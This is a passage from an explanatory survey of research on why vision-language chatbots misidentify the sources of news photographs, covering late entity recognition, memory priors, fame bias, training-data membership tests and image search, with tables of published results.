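After a model assigns an identity to an image, it still has to find the facts that go with that identity. Text-only models face the same problem with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the lower layers identify the inventor, and the upper layers use that result to find the mother. If the first step finishes too late, the model may already have passed the layers that contain the fact it needs. The researchers copied representations from later layers back into earlier ones, and this often produced the correct answer.

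*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many vision-language models identify what a picture shows too late to recall facts about it properly. When a question contains a name, such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers can start retrieving facts about it immediately. When the question comes with a picture of the glacier instead, some models don't identify it until the middle or late layers, after the early layers that would normally supply "Argentina".

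To measure the effect, they asked each of 14 models 1,000 questions about subjects it had correctly identified in pictures, once with the picture and once with the subject's name instead. For models built by adding an encoder to an existing language model, they put the named questions to the original language model. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives five of the results, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

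| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Reasoning probably helps because the model writes down the subject's name and can then retrieve facts about the subject as it would from text. Reasoning closed the gap for GPT-4o and almost closed it for Pixtral-Large. Many chatbots now reason before they answer, so late identification may have little effect on their accuracy.

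Further experiments support the explanation. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify what a picture showed from the model's activations at each layer. In three LLaVA-style models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle or late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on pictures, they did well from the start. But the classifiers only had to choose among 50 general categories, which is easier than telling one glacier from another.

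In the other experiment, the researchers took questions that the LLaVA-style models got wrong but their original language models got right. They copied the early-layer output for the name from the language model into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers. Copying the same output to a random position corrected 16%, so only about 19 points of the improvement depended on the position. Late identification seems to be a cause of lost facts in these models, but not the only one.

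Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap in five models, again using only subjects that each model could name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly from the name and 27.6% from the picture. The difference was only 4.3 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, the most modern of the five. When the researchers asked for the spouse or parent of someone in a picture, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, which means the model had identified that person without retrieving the relative's name.

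In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) studied how PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model, combines pictures and words. When they replaced its late-layer activations for the picture with those from early layers, its answers hardly changed. Doing the same to the text changed its answers drastically. The picture's representation had evidently changed little between the early and late layers, and the model attended most to it in the late layers.

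The researchers also suppressed the parts of the model that attended most to the picture. The model then more often named a common type of object instead of the specific one shown, much like guessing "Yemen" for any picture of famine. The effect on accuracy is less clear. A second model rated 83% of captions accurate before suppression and 66% after the heaviest suppression with a reported score. For answers to questions, the figure was 68% both before and after, and slightly higher at intermediate levels.

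Newer models also answer questions better from a subject's name than from its picture, but the difference can be small. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The model could name the pictured subject 35% of the time on one benchmark and 47% on the other. It answered 6% and 11% of the questions correctly from the picture, and giving it the name raised these figures only to 8% and 14%. For most questions, the model either hadn't learned the fact or couldn't retrieve it from the name.

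Late identification explains why a model might recognise Amal Hussain but fail to say where Hicks photographed her. It doesn't explain why a model would recognise her in a picture of someone else. Venhoff et al. and Cohen et al. both discarded the pictures that a model had misidentified, which are the most relevant here. One of the discarded pictures in *Too Late to Recall* showed the SS Monterey, which a model took for the RMS Mauretania, a more famous liner.

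Once a model has made that mistake, good recall could make the answer worse. A model with excellent recall could give the Mauretania's builder, launch date and record crossings, all accurate but about a different ship from the one pictured, while a model with poor recall might identify only an old ocean liner. Grok may have made the same kind of mistake about the Dawwas photograph.

### When the familiar answer wins

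Some researchers have altered pictures of familiar things to test whether models notice the change. They did not ask about provenance, but an altered picture is a kind of look-alike, because it differs from the original in a detail that changes the correct answer.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models identified the original pictures and counted the relevant parts correctly every time. The researchers then changed the pictures slightly and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

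| Subject | Change | Answer from memory | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | Two legs for a bird, four for a mammal | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or other parts | The usual number | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | The usual number | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | The usual starting set | 26.25% |
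| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | The standard size | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Original versions, and versions with the true answer reversed | The textbook answer | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | The number that the pattern predicts | 22.44% |

The average was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were the familiar ones. For example, models shown an Adidas-style shoe with four stripes tended to say it had three. The illusion questions were yes-or-no, so 50.87% is about what guessing would produce. GPT-5 and Grok 4 later showed similar weaknesses.

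A model that counts badly could give many of the same answers without relying on memory. The researchers usually added or removed a single item, so a model that missed a dog's fifth leg would answer "four" whether or not it relied on memory. Two further results make memory a more likely explanation. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", reduced accuracy by another two to six points. Removing the background more than doubled accuracy, from 17.05% to 38.14%, and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background makes the model more likely to rely on prior knowledge. Legs may also be easier to count against a blank background.

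The encoders don't seem to cause the errors on the animal images. A simple classifier that used only their output reached 95.26% on leg counting. The classifier may have been detecting traces of the editing, but if it wasn't, the models lost the information about the extra leg after the encoder. The failure would then occur where the language model identifies what the image shows.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated memory from poor perception more carefully. They used 27 classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them. They also used altered versions that reversed the true answer, for instance by making the two circles different sizes. A model answering from memory would still call them equal. The researchers asked each question both ways ("same?" and "different?") and required both answers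 to be right.

GPT-5 was right about 91.72% of the original illusions but only 4.45% of the altered ones. To find out how much of this drop came from the illusion, Sun and colleagues made matching pictures without the parts that create it, such as the surrounding circles. GPT-5 fell from 96.55% to 52.24% on these. They then compared the two drops:

R = drop with the illusion ÷ drop without it = 87.27 ÷ 44.31 ≈ 1.97

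A value above 1 means the familiar illusion made the model miss changes it would otherwise have noticed. But GPT-5 also got nearly half of the altered control pictures wrong, and those contained no illusion to remember. About half of its drop could therefore come from poor perception.

The cause varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an R of 1.30, so the illusion had a smaller extra effect. All the Qwen models were below 1, which suggests that they had trouble seeing the difference in the first place. In Claude Opus 4.1, perception and memory seemed to compete, and the size of the change affected the result. Look-alike errors may likewise have different causes in different chatbots.

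Asking GPT-5 the opposite question often would not have exposed its mistakes. In one part of the study, 31.08% of its pairs of answers across all picture types were consistent with each other but wrong. Grok's repetition of "Yemen" is equally weak evidence that the answer had any basis.

Pictures can also override memory. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight models on pictures in which objects' colours or relative sizes had been changed, such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", a model relying on memory would answer "red". The models gave the colour shown in 82% to 84% of cases, only slightly less often than for normal pictures. They were right about the relative sizes shown in 82% to 94% of cases.

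The models often answered with the colour in the picture even when the question was about the object in general. When shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour *most* strawberries are, for example, they gave the usual colour for such objects only 38% to 47% of the time. The researchers also decoded LLaVA-Next's top answer at each layer. When the question was about most strawberries, the usual colour often became a stronger candidate in the middle and late layers before the colour in the picture overtook it. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, the visible colour was usually the top answer by the middle layers.

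These results are consistent with the ones about legs and stripes. A blue strawberry on a white background is hard to miss, while a fourth stripe on a shoe is small and surrounded by normal details. Models seem to answer from what a picture shows when the difference is large and the question asks about it directly. The mother's arms in the Dawwas photograph look very different from the hospital bed in Hicks's, so a model asked who was holding the girl would probably get it right. But "Where is this from?" doesn't ask about any particular detail, and neither the arms nor the bed shows the country.

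### Why mistakes may favour famous subjects

Training could push models towards famous answers even when an obscure one fits the picture better. For two candidates, the odds work out as

odds of famous over obscure = (fit of famous ÷ fit of obscure) × (frequency of famous ÷ frequency of obscure)

where fit is the probability of such a picture if the candidate is the true subject, and frequency is how often each subject comes up. Suppose a photograph of a village church fits that church twice as well as it fits a famous cathedral, but the cathedral appears 50 times as often in the training data. The odds are then 0.5 × 50, or 25 to 1 in favour of the cathedral. If users asked about the two buildings in the same proportions, this would be the best guess, but it would be wrong nearly every time someone asked about the church.

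Some evidence suggests that models do better with famous subjects. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested how accurately models could date buildings, using Wikipedia page views to measure the buildings' fame. Vision-language models dated famous buildings more accurately than obscure ones. Conventional image classifiers often did worse on the most famous buildings, so those buildings were probably not easier to date from their appearance. The researchers think the vision-language models had memorized the dates. However, these results don't show that the models mistook obscure buildings for famous ones.

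A case in *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In some of the benchmark's tasks, an AI agent must identify an exact place from visual or textual clues, using tools such as place search and routing. Claude Opus 5 worked out the correct hotel in London but then gave the famous St Pancras station as its answer. Zhou and colleagues call this landmark bias. If their reading is right, fame can affect an answer even after the model has identified the correct place. This is only one case, though, and the mistake was about a place rather than the source of a photograph.

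*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) provides the broadest evidence that models are pulled towards familiar answers. The researchers added a misleading flag or landmark to pictures of dishes, clothing and musical instruments, then tested whether models could tell which country each item came from. Accuracy fell, and for GPT-5 the drop was larger in several regions with less training data, including parts of Africa and Latin America.

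Some of the wrong answers followed the misleading flag or landmark. The others are more revealing because nothing added to the picture suggested them. India and China were among the three most common of these unprompted answers for every model. This is a bias towards well-represented countries, which a model can have without remembering any particular picture.

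## Is resemblance to a training image really the cause?

A model biased towards well-represented countries might answer "Yemen" for any picture of famine. A model that remembered Hicks's portrait of Amal Hussain might give the same answer for the Dawwas photograph. The claim that the portrait caused Grok's mistake rests on this argument:

1. The model's training data included picture A with its caption.
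2. Picture B resembles A.
3. The model gives B the source of A.
4. Therefore, the model's memory of A caused the error.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because all three premises could be true of a model that retained nothing of the portrait and got Hussain's name from articles about the famine. Saying that A caused the error means that the model would have answered differently if A had been missing from its training data, and none of the premises establishes that. The premises are still worth checking, because the explanation fails if any of them is false.

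### Was the picture in the training data?

The first premise is hard to check because companies such as xAI and OpenAI keep their training data secret. Grok probably trained on Hicks's widely published portrait, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular item. Models often assign higher probabilities to material from their training data, so a score based on those probabilities might separate training images from others. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a random training image scores higher than a random image outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues reported an AUROC of up to 0.82 on the VL-MIA benchmark.

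Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, argue that results like this may have little to do with memory. In one half of VL-MIA, the images from outside the training data were photographs its makers collected after the models were trained. Miyamoto and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the images, without using the models under test, and it could tell the two groups apart by appearance alone, scoring 0.949.

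The researchers then built a benchmark of 6,000 images in which both groups came from similar sources and periods. They also trained their own model, OpenCLIP-LLaVA, on public images, so they knew which ones it had seen. Ten detection methods scored between 0.407 and 0.527. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best method found only 7.8% of the training images.

This was one fairly small model, and the methods relied on output probabilities, so the model may have retained traces that they missed. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found hidden differences between the two groups of images in such tests. In *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's response to a picture with its response to a corrupted copy. They call the method effective, but it would also need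 testing on matched images.

Asking a model to identify a picture is a more promising approach for closed models. *DIS-CO* (2025) tested whether models could name films from single frames, since a model that trained on a film is more likely to recognise even its less distinctive frames. Someone could similarly show Grok a fragment of Hicks's portrait, such as the bedclothes without the girl. If Grok named Hussain, it would almost certainly have trained on the picture. If it didn't, the question would remain open. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains, for text models, that failing to extract an item is not evidence that it was absent from the training data.

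### Finding the other picture

Researchers can test the second premise, resemblance, without access to the training data. They can ask people to compare the two pictures and measure the similarity with several open encoders. Grok's own encoder might give a different result, but agreement among the open ones would be reasonable evidence of resemblance.

The third premise requires someone to find picture A. That was easy in the Dawwas case, because Grok named the child. It was harder in June 2025, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs that the San Francisco Chronicle had published that day, showing National Guard troops deployed to Los Angeles sleeping on floors. ChatGPT told a user that one of them showed troops at Kabul airport in August 2021. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave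 the title "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)" and said the photograph first appeared on DVIDS, an online archive of US military images.

Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes a search of the archive for that label and publication date. It returned 78 images, none of them Newsom's photographs. This proved ChatGPT wrong, but the fact-checkers weren't looking for similar photographs. One of the 78 may well show soldiers asleep on an airport floor, and ChatGPT could have given the source of that image. If none does, ChatGPT probably attached a real archive and a real title to a plausible event.

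### Other explanations

Even if someone found the look-alike, other explanations would remain. Each predicts something that an investigator could look for.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Memory of one look-alike | The answer disappears in a model that trained on everything except that picture |
| Preference for common answers | The model gives the same source for many different pictures of the same kind |
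| Leading question | A neutral question gets a different answer |
| False caption already online | The caption is older than the answer and contains the same false details |
| Bad text search | The search log shows pages about the other event, and the answer changes when search is off |
| Image never opened | The answer stays the same when an unrelated image replaces the original |

With only a chatbot and a collection of pictures, outsiders can test whether a leading question or a common answer explains an error. Identifying a bad search usually requires the company's logs. Bad searches are a serious possibility because models readily repeat what they retrieve. When researchers gave models misleading documents about a picture in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), the wrong answers were almost always copied from those documents.

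The wording of the question probably didn't cause Grok's mistake about Yazan Abu Ful, the boy in Bernie Sanders's post. According to DW, the user asked, "What year are these images from?" The question may imply that the images are old, but it doesn't suggest Yemen. A false caption on the post itself didn't mislead Grok about the girl at the Gaza kitchen either, because the post correctly placed her in Gaza. Grok could still have found false claims elsewhere, but in these cases it rejected the correct answer it had been shown.

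A false caption can also start with a chatbot. Atkinson traced the claim that Yazan's picture came from Yemen in 2016 to Grok's replies. A fact-checker who found the claim on X a day later and didn't check the times of the posts could easily conclude that Grok had copied it.

### When two chatbots make the same mistake

When two chatbots give the same wrong source, their agreement does little to support the look-alike explanation, because most of the other explanations make agreement at least as likely.

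Grok and ChatGPT both placed a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. Resemblance to a training image is an unlikely explanation, because a post on X had already placed the fire there and it isn't clear that either model processed the video. ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models also gave the date as October 2024, according to Full Fact, but both may have retrieved the same page about an earlier fire in Tel Aviv.

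Grok also placed the sleeping troops in Afghanistan, but it may have picked up ChatGPT's answer from X. Dirks, writing for NewsGuard, traced the Afghanistan claim to a post on X that quoted ChatGPT, and Tuquero found a screenshot of the same analysis among the earliest replies to Newsom.

When a user pointed out that the Chronicle had obtained the photographs, Grok changed its answer to "likely from 2021, probably the U.S. Capitol", as quoted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. One memorized picture is unlikely to explain both answers. However, news photographers took many pictures of National Guard troops sleeping on the Capitol's floors in January 2021, so the second answer may have been a look-alike error even if the first was not.

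The Dawwas photograph, which Grok and Le Chat both placed in Yemen, is the hardest of the three to explain. By the time al-Qattaa took it on 2 August, according to Eurovision News Spotlight, social media accounts were already claiming that photographs of Yazan came from the 2016 famine in Yemen. A search for pictures of starving children in Gaza could have returned those posts. The chatbots may also have defaulted to a common answer. Orsini and Mahieddine report that Grok had already said another of al-Qattaa's photographs of a starving child in Gaza was taken in Yemen in 2016. De Diesbach told them that a chatbot might suggest "pretty much any country where there is famine".

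Neither explanation directly accounts for the name and date in Grok's answer, which are the best evidence that a look-alike image caused the error. But only Grok is known to have given those details. AFP reported that Le Chat answered Yemen, without saying that it named Hussain. The two chatbots are therefore known to have agreed only on the country, and a look-alike isn't needed to explain that.

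Even that evidence is ambiguous, because Grok could have guessed Yemen and then added Hussain's name from a memory of news articles, without any memory of her portrait.

### What models retain from training images

The look-alike explanation requires models to retain something about individual training pictures. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) found in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* that CLIP-style encoders can do this. They trained two encoders on separate sets of captioned pictures, then had each retrieve the pictures from a third collection that were closest to a caption from the first set. If the encoder trained on the caption's original picture retrieved pictures with more of the objects in it, including ones the caption didn't mention, it must have retained something about that original picture.

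With 10 million training pairs, the encoder that had trained on a picture beat the other on precision more often than it lost, by 9.1 percentage points. Without memorization, the difference would be about zero. Memorization fell as the training set grew from one million to 50 million pairs, but remained strong for a few pictures. Hiding 30% of the words in the captions during training cut the difference from 9.1 to 3.4 points, so the exact wording of captions evidently mattered.

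The encoders in the main experiments went through their training data 200 times. Vision-language models usually go through theirs only a few times, which leaves weaker traces, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A famous photograph is an exception because it appears on so many pages. Jayaraman and colleagues also found some memorization after only 20 passes.

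Their method needs a second encoder that hasn't trained on the picture, so it doesn't work on models that already exist. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replaced the second encoder with simpler ways of estimating what anyone could infer from general patterns. They found that existing open models memorized some specific examples, but usually less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. This newer method is better suited to averages than to single pictures, because in tests on image-only models, different ways of making the estimate agreed on only about 40% of pictures.

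*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticises the original test for counting only objects and ignoring features such as their arrangement. A larger problem for provenance is that neither test measures look-alike errors, in which a model attributes a new picture to the source of a training picture it resembles. Both tests start with a training caption or part of a training picture and look for traces of the rest.

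In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested whether familiar pictures help models answer questions. They gave 15 open models both diagrams from Wikipedia and versions redrawn as simple graphs with the same information. The redrawn versions should have been easier to read, so better results on the originals might mean that the models remembered them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

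| Task | Original diagram | Redrawn version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what is shown | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| Understanding how the parts relate | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Connecting the diagram to wider knowledge | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Drawing conclusions | 85.7% | 84.6% |

Models did about 2% better on the originals overall, and Chi and colleagues conclude that visual memory had a slight effect. Most of the advantage came from identifying what the diagram showed. They had no advantage in connecting it to wider knowledge, the task most like recalling a source.

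Even the 2% may not come from memory. Chi and colleagues assumed that the diagrams were in the models' training data because Wikipedia is a common source. Four people also checked the facts behind a sample of the redrawn versions and judged that an essential fact was missing or wrong in 14% to 29% of cases, depending on the checker. Missing information could easily lower a score by two points. *The Illusion of Grounding* reports no measurable difference between training and validation images from the COCO collection, although only 83 of its images came from the validation set.

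The wording of the questions mattered more. Chi and colleagues replaced the diagrams with blank images and estimated that language cues alone had an effect of about 15%. This is evidence for the common-answer explanation, but the questions were multiple-choice, and the options may have contained clues. People who ask a chatbot where a photograph comes from don't usually give it answers to choose from.

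### An experiment that would isolate the cause

To find out whether look-alikes cause wrong answers, researchers would have to compare what happens with and without one in the training data:

effect = P(model names A's source | A in training) − P(model names A's source | A not in training)

To test whether resemblance to a training image is the cause, researchers would need a model whose training images are public. Miyamoto and colleagues' OpenCLIP-LLaVA is a candidate, because anyone can search the roughly 2.3 billion captioned pictures used to train its image encoder. But its language model, Vicuna, is based on Llama 2, whose training text Meta hasn't released. Researchers could therefore check which pictures the system had trained on, but not every article. OpenCLIP-LLaVA is also much weaker than current chatbots and may be able to identify the sources of only a few news photographs.

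The researchers would then collect photographs taken after the model's training and look for similar pictures in the training data. Researchers already search routinely for copies. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that a copy detector found near-duplicates of 401 of 558 test images in a training set. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes another method, which reduces each picture to two 64-bit codes and flags pairs whose codes differ in at most five places. Neither method is likely to link the Dawwas photograph to Hicks's portrait, because neither picture copies the other. To find look-alikes, the researchers would need a broader measure of similarity and people to check the matches. They could still use the copy detectors to exclude actual copies.

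Each new photograph with a look-alike in the training data would need a control, another new photograph of the same kind of event but without a look-alike. For a famine photograph that resembles Hicks's portrait, the control might be a famine photograph with a different composition. The researchers would ask "Where is this from?" about both and count how often the model gave the portrait's source. The count for the control would show how often the model gives that answer for any picture of famine.

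The same procedure would also control for the other explanations. Turning search off would rule out errors caused by bad searches or by captions the model found online during the test. A neutral question would avoid leading the model, and asking it to describe each picture first would help confirm that it had opened the file.

In a made-up example, suppose the model names the look-alike's source for 30 of 100 photographs that have a look-alike and for six of 100 matched controls. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 34 points. About six of the 30 errors would have happened anyway, and the look-alikes would account for the other 24. If the controls had produced 28 such answers, a preference for common answers would explain nearly all 30 errors.

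Even a difference of 24 points would leave some doubt, because scenes with a look-alike in the training data may also be the ones the press covers most, and matching can't remove every such difference. Researchers could avoid this problem by training two copies of a model that differed only in whether they had seen the look-alikes, then showing both copies the same new photographs. They could also credit each look-alike to an invented photographer. If only the copy trained on the look-alikes named those photographers, neither news articles nor a preference for famous names could explain it.

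No published study appears to have run either version. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a method close to the second, though it studies preferences rather than sources. The researchers trained matched models on the same photographs and captions, but chose different near-identical copies of the photographs for each model. This changed how likely the models were to give certain answers, even to questions without images.

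## Does looking the image up help?

A search that found AFP's copy of the Dawwas photograph would have given Grok the photographer, place and date. How much a search helps depends largely on whether the system searches with the picture itself or with a description of it.

### Searching with the picture and searching with words

A reverse image search uses the picture as its query. According to Columbia Journalism Review, tools such as TinEye and Google's image search analyse a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns to create a digital fingerprint, then search their databases for matches. This doesn't require identifying what the picture shows.

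Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's 2025 test seemed instead to describe the picture in words, search the web for those words, and refine the search as results came in. For one photograph, Perplexity recognised the floods in Valencia from visible clues, then ran further searches for photographers who had covered them and found the right one. But this was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity got right.

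Searching by description can also cause a look-alike error. The Tow Center gave ChatGPT's o4-mini-high Sergey Ponomarev's photograph of a house in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. The model attributed it to the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. Columbia Journalism Review printed Ponomarev's picture beside Andrew Marienko's Associated Press photograph of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, and pointed out that "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

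A search could have brought Marienko's photograph into the context, so the model could have made this mistake without remembering it. Similar descriptions of the two pictures would have been enough, even if their embeddings were not similar. This is the Tow Center's interpretation of the model's output, though, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what the search returned.

Descriptions are imprecise because many photographs can fit the same one. Suppose 200 news photographs fit the phrase about the kitchen, and the search returns them in random order. The first result has a 1 in 200 chance of being the right one. If the model adds that the kitchen has blue tiles, and one in 20 of these kitchens does, ten candidates remain and the chance rises to 1 in 10. But the added detail helps only if the page with the photograph mentions the tiles. A news caption is more likely to name the town and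 the earthquake, which the user is trying to find out.

### Which chatbots can search with the picture?

Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, shows an AI summary with its results. In August 2025, Full Fact used Lens to search for stills from misleading videos that it had already fact-checked, and the summaries gave false or misleading information about at least ten of them.

The evidence on other chatbots is less clear. Microsoft's *Search by image with AI* (2026) contrasts Copilot's "AI image search" with traditional reverse image search, which matches a picture to similar ones online. This suggests Copilot mainly interprets the picture. Crookes, in *You can reverse image search using ChatGPT*, says ChatGPT often points users to similar images and related websites, but either kind of search could return these. GPT-5 appeared to run true reverse searches only occasionally in the Tow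 Center's test. For Grok and Claude, that test remains the best public evidence, but both have had several new versions since.

To check whether a chatbot matched an image or searched with a description of it, users can upload a published photograph of an ordinary scene, ask for the addresses of pages that contain it, and open those pages. If a page shows exactly the same photograph, the chatbot probably matched the image, since a description of an ordinary scene would be unlikely to lead there. If the pages show similar scenes instead, it probably searched with words. The result applies only to that attempt, because a chatbot may use different tools the next time.

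### How often a search finds a usable page

Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, measured how much a true reverse search helps. Their dataset, 5Pils, has 1,676 images from articles by fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan. For each image, a system has to answer five questions:

1. Has anyone used the image before?
2. Who made it?
3. When did they make it?
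4. Where?
5. Why?

The researchers' system sent each image to Google's reverse image search and collected the text of the pages it found. It ranked the pages by how closely their embeddings matched the image's and gave the top three to a model. The researchers excluded fact-checks by other organisations and anything published after the original article, so that the system couldn't copy the answer.

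The search found at least one usable page for 66.2% of the images that had known earlier copies. Human fact-checkers can do better by trying other search engines and opening social media posts, which the system usually couldn't read. But the 66.2% excludes images with no known earlier copy, such as a private snapshot posted for the first time, which a reverse search can't trace.

The table shows how GPT-4 did with the image, the pages or both. The source and location scores measure how much of the wording matches the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

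| GPT-4 received | Source | Exact date | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture only | 2.78 | 0.17% | 15.73 |
| The pages only | 4.18 | 7.58% | 24.95 |
| Both | 6.54 | 6.31% | 27.63 |

The pages helped with every question, but the scores for source stayed very low. The best was 8.06, after the researchers gave GPT-4 two worked examples. The low scores are partly due to the scoring method. In one case GPT-4 correctly named the photographer but scored zero because the fact-check named only the website that carried the picture.

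Tonglet and colleagues give partial credit for dates that are nearly right. An answer that is d years off scores 1/(1 + d), and the best model averaged 39.42%. The researchers interpret this as an average error of about a year and a half, but the true average is probably larger. For example, if one answer is exactly right and another is nine years off, their scores are 100% and 10%, which average 55%. A single answer with that score would be only about ten months off, but the average error of the two answers is four and a half years.

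The researchers also examined GPT-4's answers about 100 images. Of these answers, 17.9% were wrong because of irrelevant evidence and 4.2% because GPT-4 had misread the picture. The researchers didn't count how many of the irrelevant pages concerned a look-alike. The models in this study are now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The 66.2% figure depends on the search engine rather than the model, but it is also from 2024.

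### When no copy is online

When a reverse search finds nothing, a system can look for news articles about the event instead. Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026), in *NewsRECON*, tested this with 88,859 articles from the New York Times and the Guardian, published between 2010 and 2023. A language model first wrote up to five captions for each article, describing pictures that might illustrate it. NewsRECON then works in four steps:

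1. It compares the photograph's embedding with those of the captions and selects the closest articles.
2. It ranks these articles again by how well the photograph fits the sentence "An image from …", completed with the article's location.
3. To estimate the date, it groups articles that share a location and appeared around the same time. It ranks the groups by how well the photograph fits a sentence naming that place and period.
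4. It gives the three best articles to a vision-language model, along with the photograph.

The researchers tested NewsRECON on New York Times photographs from 2021 or earlier. They removed every article that contained a test photograph, so NewsRECON could find other coverage of an event but not the picture itself.

Their main measure is the GREAT score, which combines location and date. The location part is

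GREAT_loc = max(0, 1 − d/1000),

where d is the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true locations. An answer 250 kilometres off scores 0.75, and one more than 1,000 kilometres off scores zero. The date part is a weighted average of separate scores for the century, decade, year, month and day. The century is either right or wrong. For each of the other units u, the score is

S_u = max(0, 1 − |true_u − predicted_u| / T_u),

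where T_u is the error at which the score reaches zero. For days, T is 15, so an answer of the 12th instead of the 18th scores 0.6. GREAT is a weighted average of the location and date parts, and the published results fit equal weights.

The table gives results for three open-weight models with and without the articles. The first two rows show how well the top article predicted the answer without a vision-language model to interpret it.

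| System | Exact date | Exact location | GREAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top article from a search by description | 2.9% | 11.4% | 43.2 |
| Top article from NewsRECON | 3.2% | 30.0% | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 3.2% | 32.5% | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B with articles | 4.8% | 35.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.3% | 26.7% | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with articles | 4.1% | 34.8% | 59.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5% | 16.0% | 42.4 |
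| InternVL3.5-8B with articles | 3.8% | 33.4% | 56.9 |

The articles improved every model, especially at naming the location. But even the best combination gave the exact date for fewer than one photograph in 20. GREAT scores don't show this, because a model gets credit for the right century and decade. Another model, Molmo2-8B, scored 51.0 on the date part but gave the exact date only 0.8% of the time.

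For the search by description, Qwen2.5VL-7B generated a caption for the photograph, and the system looked for articles with similar captions. Most of the search's errors came from captions too generic to match a specific article. The comparison with NewsRECON isn't quite fair, because the researchers had trained NewsRECON on this task. In a separate test, an untrained version of its encoder ranked an article from the right location first 14.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% after training and the second ranking step. So the training may account for much of NewsRECON's advantage.

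Tonglet and colleagues also tried representing each article by its photograph instead of by captions, so that the system compared pictures with pictures. This made it worse at finding articles from the right place and time. Even after training, its success rate within the first 100 results was 29.5%, compared with 43.7% for captions. The researchers suggest that pictures contain more misleading cues. For example, the same flag may appear in photographs of two different events in one country. When there is no exact copy to find, the most similar picture may well be a poor guide to the event.

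In a check of 50 photographs, the articles led Qwen2.5VL-7B to correct five wrong locations but also to replace six correct ones with wrong ones. The larger test showed a net gain, so the near-even split here may be partly chance.

A second test used 624 images from fact-checks. Reverse image search engines had found no pages for 172 of them (28%). COVE, an earlier system that uses reverse search, did best on the full set, but on those 172 images, Qwen2.5VL-7B with NewsRECON's articles beat COVE by more than eight points on GREAT. A sensible system would therefore run a reverse search first and turn to articles only if it found no copy. Neither test measured whether a system could identify the photographer, and another outlet's article about the same event would rarely name the photographer.

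### Reference pictures of people, places and events

A system can also collect labelled pictures of whatever it thinks a photograph shows and compare them with the photograph. Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) tested this on a related task in *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*. They gave four open-weight models a news photograph and asked whether it showed a person, place or event named in the accompanying article. They then asked again with up to 20 reference pictures from Google, Bing and Wikidata, showing the models one picture at a time and taking the majority answer. The table gives accuracy on one of their English-language datasets, without and with the reference pictures.

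| Model | People | Places | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 66% → 73% | 81% → 78% | 76% → 72% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 61% → 78% | 79% → 73% | 71% → 77% |
| Mantis | 63% → 84% | 79% → 74% | 73% → 74% |
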